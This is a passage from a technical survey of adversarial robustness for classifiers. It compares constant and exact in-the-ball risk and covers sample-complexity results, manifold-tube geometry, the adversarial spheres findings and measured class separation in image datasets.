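How serious the conflict is depends on k. For k = 10, the true rule's risk is only 1.1%, but that is still eleven times the always-no classifier's 0.1%. The gap widens if the adversary is allowed more flips. With k = 3, the true rule's risk rises to 7/8 for two flips and to 1 for three, while the always-no classifier's stays at 1/8. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that the always-no classifier beats the true rule for every monotone conjunction when the adversary has one flip.

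### Parity

A parity rule labels a string positive if an odd number of bits are on among certain chosen positions. Computers use such rules to detect transmission errors because flipping any one of those bits changes the label. The true rule therefore fails the robustness test on every string, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1, the highest possible. A classifier that gives every string the same label has a risk of only 1/2, although it is no more accurate than a coin toss.

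Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that accuracy and robustness can conflict in a simple setting, and argued that robust classifiers learn different features from ordinary ones. For parity, the two conflict because the robustness score counts a correct change of label as a failure, regardless of the classifier's features or training.

### What the exact version repairs

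Under exact-in-the-ball risk, the true rule has a risk of 0, whatever the rule, the budget or the distribution. The always-no classifier now fails wherever the adversary can reach an input whose true label is "yes". In the three-bit problem, the adversary can do this from 111 and from the three patterns with one bit off, so the classifier's risk is 4/8.

Diochnos and colleagues discuss a third score, prediction-change risk, which compares h(z) with h(x) and so does not use the true labels. The table gives all three scores for one flip.

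| Problem and classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits, true rule | 0 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 0 |
| Three bits, always no | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 4/8 |
| Parity, true rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity, always no | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Exact-in-the-ball risk can also reveal incorrect robustness requirements. In the number line example with epsilon at 0.4 and two equally likely training examples, the classifier that switches at 0.5 has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0 but an exact-in-the-ball risk of 1/2, because it mislabels part of the ball around 0. The true rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/2 and an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0.

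The two risks agree under label invariance. Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption "truth proximity" and think it reasonable for images that look alike to people. They recommend the exact version as the default because the assumption does not always hold.

They also mention a stricter test, which counts an altered input against the classifier only if the label the classifier gives it is wrong for both the original and the altered input. In the three-bit problem, the true rule scores 0 on this test and the always-no classifier scores 1/8, so the ranking is again correct. But this test also needs the true label of every altered input.

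### What the exact version costs

A dataset supplies true labels only for the inputs it contains. A developer can compute constant-in-the-ball risk from those labels and the classifier, but exact-in-the-ball risk also requires the true label of every string in every ball. With 100-bit inputs and up to three flips, one ball contains 166,751 strings. A verifier could avoid listing them if it had a formula for the true rule, but a developer with that formula would have little reason to train a classifier. For images, human judges would have to supply the labels, and Gourdeau cites a 1992 finding that people often could not make sense of handwritten characters generated by a learning algorithm.

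Some of these labels may be for inputs that never occur. Suppose bits 1 and 2 are always equal in the data, and the true rule is either "answer with bit 1" or "answer with bit 2". The rules agree on every input that occurs, so no amount of data can determine which is true. If the adversary flips either bit, the rules disagree, and any classifier must be wrong under one of them. If a coin toss decides which rule is true, every learning method therefore has an expected exact-in-the-ball risk of at least 1/2. The strings whose first two bits differ are off-manifold, but the exact definition still requires correct labels for them.

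Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to almost every class of rules. They ask whether a learner can guarantee low risk for every data distribution from a number of examples that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When an adversary can flip even one bit, the learner can do this only if the class contains just one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input.

The constant version has no such obstacle. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robust learning in this sense needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Their bound depends on the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d and some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, then about

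(d + log(1/δ)) / a

examples are enough to bring the risk below a with probability 1 − δ. Without such a classifier, the denominator becomes a², and the guarantee is a risk within a of the lowest in the class. The method trains many classifiers, each on a random selection of about half the examples, and combines their answers. Montasser proved the zero-risk case slightly earlier in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026).

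The conflict with accuracy remains despite this guarantee. In the three-bit problem, if the class includes the always-no classifier, the lowest risk is 1/8. With enough data, the learner must return a classifier whose risk is close to 1/8, so it cannot return the true rule, whose risk is 4/8. Learning is easier under the constant definition partly because the learner does not have to find the true rule.

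### Rules that a sample never reveals

Even when all strings are equally likely, a sample may contain no evidence of the rule. Diochnos and colleagues demonstrated this with FIND-S, a standard algorithm, on strings of 100 bits. FIND-S starts by requiring all 100 bits to be on, then drops every bit that is off in some "yes" example. They gave it 7,232 examples, repeated this 500 times for each of 30 rule lengths, and measured the average number of bits an adversary had to flip.

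If the true rule requires 20 bits, only about one string in a million is a "yes". The training data almost never includes one, so the algorithm keeps all 100 bits in its rule. Under the constant and prediction-change definitions, the adversary then needs about 50 flips, because it has to turn on every bit that is off before the classifier outputs "yes". Under the exact definition it needs only about 10, because turning on the missing bits among the 20 that matter makes the true label "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no". The first two definitions make the classifier look five times as robust. A second algorithm, which returns only short rules, gave similar results under all three definitions.

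The same paper proves a limit on the robustness of every classifier that makes any errors, assuming all strings are equally likely. If a classifier has an ordinary error of 1%, an adversary who can flip about 1.17√n of the n bits can raise its exact-in-the-ball risk to 50%. For n = 10,000, that is 117 flips, or 1.2% of the bits. The proof uses the fact that any set containing 1% of all strings lies within that distance of at least half of them. Diochnos and colleagues note that this result does not cover distributions that produce images or voices.

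Gourdeau proves a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn a classifier with low exact-in-the-ball risk. For monotone conjunctions with all strings equally likely, any learning method needs at least 2^(κρ) examples, for any κ below 2 and large enough n and ρ. When κ is close to 2, each extra flip allowed nearly quadruples this bound.

For example, suppose an adversary can flip up to 10 bits. Rules A and B each label a string "yes" when 20 specific bits are all on, and the two rules have no bits in common. In a sample of 100,000 strings, there is an 83% chance that neither rule labels any string "yes", and the learner then cannot tell the rules apart. But 59% of strings already have at least 10 of B's bits on, so the adversary can turn on the rest. The altered string is then a "yes" under B and almost always a "no" under A, so whatever the classifier answers, it is wrong under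 one of the rules. Its average risk over the two is therefore at least about 29%. On unaltered strings, always answering "no" would be almost perfectly accurate under either rule.

Gourdeau finds that the threshold is a budget of about log n. If ρ = log₂ n, 4^ρ is n², which is manageable, but if ρ = √n, 4^ρ grows faster than any fixed power of n. Below the threshold, a learner can succeed with both short and long rules. For a rule that requires 5 of 100 bits, one example in 32 is a "yes", and a few hundred examples usually identify the rule exactly. For a rule that requires 30 bits, an adversary with three flips can reach a "yes" from only about four strings in a million, so always answering "no" is good enough. The positive result also covers distributions in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor.

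The same threshold applies to decision lists, which are chains of "if, then, otherwise" rules. It does not apply to parity, because under these distributions a learner can identify the parity rule exactly from a reasonable number of examples, and its exact-in-the-ball risk is then 0 for any budget. Parity is therefore among the easiest rules to learn robustly under the exact definition, even though it has the worst possible score under the constant one.

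A learner that can ask for the labels of chosen strings can do much better. It can find any monotone conjunction by starting with the string in which all bits are on, which is always a "yes", and turning off one bit at a time to see whether the answer changes. For n = 100 this takes 100 questions. However, the all-on string has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the learner is asking about inputs that will practically never occur. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) examines learners that may ask only about strings near their training examples. According to Gourdeau's summary, the number of questions needed for conjunctions still grows exponentially with the budget.

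A learner can learn many classes under any distribution if it can ask a more powerful kind of question, namely whether its classifier is correct throughout a ball, and receive a counterexample if it is not. The ball must be as large as the adversary's. In practice, someone would have to find those counterexamples, which again requires true labels throughout the ball. Gourdeau and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that requiring correctness in an entire ball may be "asking for too much".

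### Which definition suits which task

In the document example, the right definition depends on why the bit flipped. If a scanner misread a document that is on file, the right answer is still the one for the original record, as the constant definition requires. If the applicant withdrew the document, the application is now incomplete, and the classifier should label it that way, as the exact definition requires.

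When flips are recording errors, redundancy can make the constant definition achievable. Suppose the answer is a single bit and the system stores three copies of it. A majority vote over the copies is still correct after any one flip, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 0. If a developer instead defined the true label as the value of the first copy and used the exact definition, the majority vote would have a risk of 1, because flipping the first copy would change the supposedly correct answer but not the vote. The exact definition therefore depends on someone assigning the right labels to damaged inputs.

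Gourdeau recommends choosing the definition to suit the task. The constant definition is reasonable when the classes are far apart, as with photographs of boats and dogs. The exact definition is more relevant when many inputs lie near a true class boundary and the classifier's output should change with the true label. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) responds to the conflict by letting the size of the ball vary with the data.

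The direction of an attack can also matter. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) gives the example of loan approval, where an applicant who already qualifies has no reason to change their application. A suitable robustness score would count only changes to applications that should be refused. It would still have to distinguish an applicant who hides a debt, whose true label stays the same, from one who pays it off and now qualifies.

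## Spheres and planes, where the shape of the data is known

In the binary problems every string could occur, so an adversary never left the data manifold, but almost every small change to an image probably leaves it. To study that case, researchers construct data whose manifold they know exactly, such as planes or spheres in a high-dimensional space. They can then compare the balls around the training examples, which a specification covers, with the tube around the whole manifold, which it is meant to cover. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell made this comparison and concluded that the balls are a poor substitute for the tube when the codimension is high. Their geometric argument is sound, but their experiments suggest that it explains only some of the networks' errors.

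### The tube, the decision axis and its reach

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give each class its own manifold and define the data manifold as the union of these manifolds. Each class therefore has its own tube, and a robust classifier must give that class's label throughout it. Even if a class's manifold has low dimension, its tube has the full dimension of the space. The tube around a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space, for example, is a three-dimensional solid.

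The best place for a decision boundary is the decision axis, the set of points that are equally near to two classes and no nearer to any other class. For two parallel planes that are 2 apart, the decision axis is the plane midway between them. For two concentric circles of radii 1 and 3 in two dimensions, it is the circle of radius 2 with the same centre.

The reach of the decision axis is its smallest distance from the data, which is 1 in both examples. The reach always equals half the smallest distance between two classes, because the midpoint of the closest pair lies on the axis. Requiring ε to be less than the reach therefore applies the 2-epsilon rule to the whole manifold instead of the training examples. The tubes of different classes then do not meet, and the decision axis is a boundary that classifies every point in them correctly.

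If ε is larger than the reach, the tubes overlap and no classifier can be right everywhere. The best possible accuracy over the tubes is then 1 minus half the overlap's share of their combined volume. In three dimensions, the tubes around the two planes are slabs. With ε = 1.25, they overlap in a layer 0.5 thick and together span 4.5, so the best accuracy is 1 − ½ × 0.5/4.5, or about 94%.

This framework assumes label invariance, because it defines the correct label for a point off the manifold as the label of the nearest class. Like the 2-epsilon rule, keeping ε below the reach therefore prevents contradictory requirements, but it prevents incorrect ones only if the true label is also that of the nearest class. This holds by construction for the planes and spheres, so the only assumption left to test is that the balls are a good substitute for the tube.

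### How balls can cover a plane and miss its tube

If training examples lie on a flat square in a high-dimensional space, in a grid with a spacing of √2 (about 1.41), the centre of each grid cell is exactly 1 away from the four examples at its corners. Balls of radius 1 (in the ℓ2 norm) around the examples therefore cover the whole square, so a classifier that is correct throughout every ball is correct on every real input.

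The balls leave gaps off the square. At distance h from the plane, each ball's cross-section is a disc of radius √(1 − h²), and no ball covers any point directly above the centre of a grid cell.

| Distance from the plane | Radius of each disc | Share of positions inside a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 3% |

These shares are the same in any dimension, but the fraction of the tube at each distance changes. If c independent directions lead off the plane, the part of the tube within distance h of the plane contains a fraction hᶜ of its volume. In three dimensions c is 1, so half of the tube lies within 0.5 of the plane. In 100 dimensions c is 98, so only 0.9⁹⁸, or 0.003%, of the tube lies within 0.9 of the plane. Almost all of it is near the outer surface, where the balls are very small.

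Khoury and Hadfield-Menell turn this into a bound by adding up the volumes of the balls as if none overlapped and dividing by a lower bound on the volume of the tube. For n examples on a k-dimensional manifold of k-dimensional volume V, in a space of d dimensions, the balls cover at most

[π^(k/2) × Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] × nεᵏ / V

of the tube. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and ε must be small enough that the tube does not run into itself. For the grid on the square, everything cancels except π/d. The covered share is then at most 79% in 4 dimensions, 3% in 100 and 0.3% in 1,000.

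The share of the tube that the balls fill falls faster with d − k for manifolds of higher dimension, roughly as (d − k) to the power −k/2. Suppose the manifold were a flat 12-dimensional cube in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, with a grid of examples just dense enough for the balls to cover it. By the same formula, the balls would fill at most about two ten-billionths of the tube.

Adding examples improves coverage of the tube only slowly. A grid of 225 examples is enough to cover a square with sides of 20, but filling the square's tube in 1,000 dimensions takes at least 64,000 balls of radius 1. Even that figure understates the number needed because, as with the discs along a curve, no finite set of balls centred on the plane can fill a tube of the same radius.

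These volumes exaggerate the danger, however, because an attacker does not pick a point at random from the tube. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can reach only the points within 0.5 of the plane. In 1,000 dimensions, those points make up a negligible part of the tube's volume, and the balls still cover 96% of positions at a distance of 0.5. The bound proves that most of the tube is unprotected, but not that an attacker with a moderate budget can easily get outside the balls.

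### How many examples each method needs

One way to close the gaps is to use balls wider than the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell analyse a ball-based training method that guarantees the right label within a distance r of every training example, where r is the reach. They compare it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. For each method, they ask how densely the examples must cover the manifold before the method is right throughout a tube of radius ε.

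Suppose that every point of the manifold has a training example of its own class within distance δ. A point in the tube is at most ε from its class's manifold, so by the triangle inequality it is at most ε + δ from an example of the right class. Ball-based training is right there if the example's ball contains the point:

ε + δ ≤ r, or δ ≤ r − ε.

The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs the right class to have the closest example. The classes are at least 2r apart, so every example of another class is at least 2r − ε away. The condition is therefore

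ε + δ ≤ 2r − ε, or δ ≤ 2(r − ε).

The nearest-neighbour classifier therefore works with examples twice as far apart. On a k-dimensional manifold, doubling the spacing divides the number of examples needed by 2ᵏ.

For the two planes, Pythagoras's theorem gives the exact conditions. A point at distance ε from a plane can be as far as √(ε² + δ²) from the nearest example. With r = 1, ball-based training needs δ ≤ √(1 − ε²), and the nearest-neighbour classifier needs δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε). Ball-based training then requires more examples by a factor of

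2ᵏ / (1 + ε)^(k/2),

which is always more than 2^(k/2) because ε is less than 1. When ε = 0.5, the factor is 2.7 for a 2-dimensional plane and about 18,000 for a 20-dimensional one.

Neither condition contains d, so once the balls are somewhat larger than ε, the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the manifold and no longer on the codimension. For example, with δ = 0.5, balls of radius 1 contain every point within 0.87 of the planes, whether the space has 3 dimensions or 3,000.

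The comparison also depends on the strong assumption that a model trained on balls may do anything outside them. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) defines ball-based training as any method that is right inside the balls, and the nearest-neighbour classifier satisfies that definition too. A point within r of a training example is at least r from every other class, so its nearest example has the right label (ties aside). The theorem therefore compares the worst classifier that meets the ball requirement with one particular classifier that also meets it. This is the right comparison for verification, since a proof about the balls guarantees nothing elsewhere, but it is pessimistic for training because real networks generalise beyond the balls in some regular way.

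Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied simple networks trained without adversarial examples on data from a flat manifold. Each training step changes the first layer's weights by a combination of the training inputs. These inputs have no component at right angles to the manifold, so the weights in those directions keep their random starting values. Melamed and colleagues prove that an attacker can exploit these weights to change the network's label with a small step at right angles to the data. Their bound on the size of the necessary step falls as the share of off-manifold directions rises. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the network more robust.

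*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) likewise proves that, for two-layer networks, higher codimension increases vulnerability off the manifold without affecting accuracy on the data. In these results, the effect of high codimension is unrelated to how much of the tube the balls cover.

### Experiments on circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested their theory on two datasets whose codimension they could raise by adding dimensions in which the data does not vary. One is two circles with radii 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each. The other is two parallel squares, 2 apart and with sides of length 20, with 450 training points in a grid. The test points on the squares are the centres of the grid cells, as far from the training data as possible. The classifiers were networks with one hidden layer of 100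 neurons, and the results were averaged over 20 training runs.

Networks given ordinary training on the circles became steadily less robust as the codimension rose. Most of the attacks pointed in directions nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The table compares the share of attacks that did so with the share of random directions that would.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of a right angle to the circle | Random directions within 10° |
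|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | Over 99% |

In codimension 1 and 10, the attacks clearly favour directions off the manifold. The figures for codimension 100 and 500 are very little evidence of such a preference, because nearly every direction in a space with that many dimensions leads off the circle.

On the squares, the researchers used adversarial training with balls of radius 1. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and the attack size needed to cause errors fell as the codimension rose. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors at any codimension. This test suits it unusually well, because the two squares have the same bounds and the same kind of grid. If the grids line up, its decision boundary is exactly the plane midway between the squares, which is the best possible boundary.

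The 2019 follow-up gives evidence that poor coverage is not the main reason adversarial training got worse. It scores each method by its average accuracy over a range of attack sizes and compares balls with Voronoi cells, which assign every point to its nearest training example and so leave no gaps.

| Codimension | Share of the tube that balls can cover | Score, training with balls | Score, training with Voronoi cells |
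|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 26% | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 500 | At most 0.6% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The score in the second row fell by only 0.07 between the two codimensions, although coverage dropped sharply. It should have fallen much further if the networks had behaved arbitrarily outside the balls. The score fell by the same amount when the protected regions had no gaps, so something other than coverage caused the decline, although larger regions helped at both codimensions.

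The theory assumes that the trained network gives the right label throughout every ball, and part of the cause may be that adversarial training did not achieve this. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that the loss of their adversarially trained network was nearly flat around the data, which weakened the PGD attack used in training. Two other attacks, which follow only the direction of the loss's slope and ignore its steepness, did better. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tried denser grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points. With 1,682 points, a network that was right throughout every ball would have resisted all attacks smaller than 0.87 at any codimension. The follow-up reports that denser grids brought no notable improvement at high codimension, so these networks were probably also making mistakes inside the balls.

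An ε below the reach ensures that a robust classifier exists, but a given network may be too small to represent it. The decision boundary of a ReLU network in the plane consists of straight segments. Three segments are enough to separate concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, since a triangle fits between them. For ε = 0.9 the boundary has to stay between radius 1.9 and 2.1, which takes 8 segments, and for ε = 0.99 it takes 23. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that for spheres in d dimensions the number of flat pieces needed grows exponentially with d when ε is close to the reach.

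The same paper tested nearest-neighbour classification on MNIST digits. At ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, the nearest-neighbour classifier was 78% accurate on altered images that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and the fixed-label requirement is contradictory at that distance anyway. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled that classifier too, while the network withstood it.

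### Concentric spheres under two norms

The discussion so far has used the ℓ2 norm, in which balls are round. In the ℓ∞ norm they are cubes, and the decision axis is in a different place. For two concentric spheres in d dimensions with radii 1 and 3, the ℓ2 decision axis is the sphere of radius 2, and every point on it is at distance 1 from the data.

To find a point on the ℓ∞ decision axis, place a small cube on the north pole of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then equally near to both spheres in the ℓ∞ norm. If the cube's sides have length 2Δ, its upper corners have one coordinate equal to 1 + 2Δ and d − 1 coordinates of size Δ, so

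(d − 1)Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 9.

The solution is Δ = 0.93 in 2 dimensions, 0.26 in 100 and 0.09 in 1,000. It shrinks because the corners of a cube are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are. If a classifier learns the ℓ∞ decision axis in 1,000 dimensions, an ℓ2 change of 0.09 at the pole is enough to cross it, whereas crossing the sphere of radius 2 would take a change of 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks for ℓ∞ robustness on such spheres, and the networks' ℓ2 robustness did fall as the dimension rose.

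They conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. The decision axes do differ, but the example does not support this conclusion under the paper's own measure of robustness, the smallest distance between the boundary and the data. The points on the two spheres whose coordinates are all equal and positive are 2/√d apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Every boundary must pass between them, so none can stay more than 1/√d from the data. The sphere of radius 2 achieves exactly 1/√d, because a change of ℓ2 size 1 must alter at least one coordinate by at least that much, so it is optimal in both norms. The example does prove that a classifier can have the best possible ℓ∞ robustness and still be very weak in the ℓ2 norm.

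Classifiers for real digits show a similar pattern. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite an MNIST network trained for ℓ∞ robustness whose accuracy fell to 35% under ℓ2 attacks, and another model that kept 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but only 8% under ℓ∞ attacks. Other researchers had described the first network as overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that it did what it was trained to do, since training for robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness in another.

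### Errors on the sphere itself

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions to argue for a different explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, then tested it on 20 million more and found no errors.

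They then ran an attack that could move inputs only along the sphere, so every altered input was still a possible input with the same true label. The attack found errors near typical points. The average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. These errors lie on the data manifold, so they can't be explained by the idea that networks classify correctly on the manifold and fail just off it. The attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, but this does not prove that there are none.

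Gilmer and colleagues prove that such closeness is unavoidable for any classifier that makes errors on the sphere. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the upper tail of a normal distribution equals the error rate. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the limit is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23 because, as with the bit strings, even a small set of errors is close to most of the space in high dimensions. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to this limit.

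On these spheres, therefore, a classifier can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors. In contrast, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that their networks classified points on circles and planes well but still had adversarial examples around those shapes.

Sampling density accounts for the difference. The planes are 2-dimensional, and 450 examples are enough to put every point within a distance of 1 of an example, which is half the distance between the planes. The spheres have codimension 1, but each is 499-dimensional. Even with 25 million training examples on the inner sphere, a new point on that sphere is typically about 1.2 from the nearest example, four times the distance to the other sphere. Placing an example within 0.3 of every point would take more than 10²⁶⁰ examples. Balls around the training examples that are small enough to avoid the other class therefore cover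 practically none of the sphere or the tube around it.

At this density the nearest-neighbour classifier also loses its advantage. For a typical point on the outer sphere, the nearest outer example is about 1.6 away and the nearest inner example about 1.4, so the classifier mislabels nearly the entire outer sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) also describes constructed data on which nearest-neighbour classifiers are vulnerable.

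A model with the right structure needs far fewer examples. Gilmer and colleagues tried a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 axes of the ellipsoid have suitable lengths. When trained on 50 million points, it had no errors anywhere. When trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but 325 of the axes had the wrong length, and an attacker could find errors along them. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an ideal model that treats all rotations of an input alike would make no errors on the spheres, because training on one example would in effect be training on every point at that radius.

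### From spheres to images

Images seem to have high codimension, like the circles and planes. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate that the photographs in one class of CIFAR-10 vary in about 20 dimensions, out of 3,072. They also sampled the inputs that an ordinary network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, most of which look like noise to people. These inputs varied in about 3,060 dimensions. The region that the network confidently labels "cat" therefore extends in nearly every direction, far beyond the images that people would call cats.

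But images are also sparsely sampled, like the high-dimensional spheres. A grid with ten examples along each of 20 directions has 10²⁰ points, far more than any image dataset. The guarantees for densely sampled manifolds are therefore of little use for image classifiers. An error on an image may lie on or off the manifold, and it may be impossible to determine which.

The limit that Gilmer and colleagues proved for spheres does not carry over to images either. They tested this on MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images, yet the average ℓ2 distance from an image to this set is 6.59. The average distance to an error was 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained one with an error rate of 1.4%. Robustness on MNIST can thus improve a great deal without a drop in ordinary errors, because digits vary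 mostly along about 100 directions, whereas a sphere extends equally in every direction.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to estimate from a dataset how close a small set of errors must be to the rest of the data. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), those results and later, more accurate estimates show that this closeness explains only a small part of the vulnerability of existing image classifiers. Zhao therefore treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

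Higher resolution does seem to make classifiers easier to fool. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced the same photographs to several sizes and trained a separate classifier on each size. Every class occupied a tiny part of the input space, and its share shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. Under those conditions, a standard theorem that adversarial examples are inevitable no longer provides any guarantee. The classifiers still became easier to fool as resolution increased, and the paper leaves open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

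"Easier" here refers to the average squared change per pixel value. For one classifier of seed photographs, this change, measured at the level needed to fool it on 90% of images, fell tenfold when the resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. But the number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the total ℓ2 size of the change roughly doubled. The high-resolution classifier would therefore count as more robust under a specification with a fixed ℓ2 radius, but less robust under one that limits the average change per pixel.

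Spheres and planes also cannot show where the true label of an image changes. Researchers who design these datasets can assign each point near a plane to that plane's class, but people do not classify images by pixel distance.

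## Measured distances between classes in image datasets

The manifold of natural images is unknown, but the distances between classes in a dataset can be measured. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) reports these distances for four image datasets. The classes were far enough apart that robustness at the radii then in use imposed no contradictory requirements. The paper concludes that image classifiers do not have to give up accuracy to become robust, but the measurements support only a narrower conclusion.

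### The measurements

Yang and colleagues measured distances between classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of digits on house fronts) and Restricted ImageNet (images from some of ImageNet's classes, sorted into nine groups). For every training image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest of these distances is the separation. They then measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label.

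| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Separation, training images | Separation, test to training | Contradictory from ε = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column gives half the separation of the training images, which is the radius at which the 2-epsilon rule begins to fail. All four datasets satisfy the rule at their usual radius. SVHN has the smallest margin, since its usual radius is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale and contradictions begin at 12.

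Two of the datasets pass only because the researchers first removed a few images. In SVHN, one picture appeared twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5. Another two images were very close together, apparently because one was noisy and mislabelled. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the separation to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures each appeared twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two other images were very noisy. Duplicates with different labels reduce the separation to 0, which makes the requirement contradictory at every radius. They barely affect a classifier's score, however, because the classifier has to fail on only one copy of each duplicated picture.

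Yang and colleagues also repeated the measurement after assigning the labels at random. CIFAR-10's separation fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and MNIST's fell from 0.737 to 0.231. Both are still above 2ε, so the datasets pass the 2-epsilon rule even with random labels.

The averages explain why. With ten random labels, the nearest image of a "different class" is usually just the nearest image. On CIFAR-10 the average distance to it was 0.476, and with the real labels the average distance to another class was 0.479. Pixel distance therefore hardly distinguishes a cat's nearest fellow cat from its nearest dog, and the classes are separated mainly because every image is far from every other. (On MNIST the averages differ more, at 0.902 and 0.990.)

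*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) repeats the finding that classes in real datasets are separated by several times the usual perturbation radius, and adds a second condition, that images of the same class cluster together. An image can be far from every other class but even further from the rest of its own, which is why the nearest-neighbour classifier failed on the 500-dimensional spheres.

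### Why separation implies that a robust classifier exists

Suppose that every class is at least 2r from every other class. Yang and colleagues give an input x one score for each class i,

f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r,

where dist is the distance to the nearest member of the class, and choose the class with the lowest score. If x belongs to class y, its score for y is 0 and its other scores are at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving x by less than r changes its distance to any class by less than r, so each score changes by less than 1. The score for y stays below 1 and all the others stay above 1, so the label is still y.

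This classifier correctly classifies every real input and every point in the ball of radius r around it. Its scores also satisfy Lipschitz robustness with L = 1/r. When there are two classes, its decision boundary is the decision axis defined by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell.

The researchers also checked whether ordinary neural networks could represent such a labelling, because the formula uses the distance to every possible image in a class and is not itself a network. They trained the networks on the test images. Under attack at the usual radii, these networks correctly labelled 99.98% of the test images in MNIST, 99.90% in SVHN and 99.99% in CIFAR-10. The networks are evidently large enough to represent the labelling, but the experiment did not test them on images they had not seen.

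Without that advantage, the results were much worse. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training was 93.8% accurate but got every attacked image wrong. Adversarial training lowered accuracy to 83.5% and raised robust accuracy, the share of test images still labelled correctly under attack, to 43.5%. The same network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images, so its robustness generalised poorly to new images. The best result came from combining TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output within the ball, with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. This combination reached 84.7% accuracy and 52.3% robust accuracy.

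Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not inherent" and results from current training methods. They respond to Tsipras and colleagues, who had proved that the two can conflict under two conditions that don't match the measurements on images. First, the features in the proof follow normal distributions, which extend without limit, so the classes overlap and their separation is 0. Second, the attacker can shift each feature by at least the distance between the class averages.

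### What the gaps in a sample leave open

The proof requires the distance between entire classes, including every image that could occur. The distance measured between finite samples of those classes is always at least as large. For example, if class A fills the interval from 0 to 0.5 and class B fills the interval from 0.5 to 1, the true distance is 0, but with ten random examples of each class, the closest pair from different classes will be about 0.09 apart on average. With a hundred examples of each, that average falls to about 0.01.

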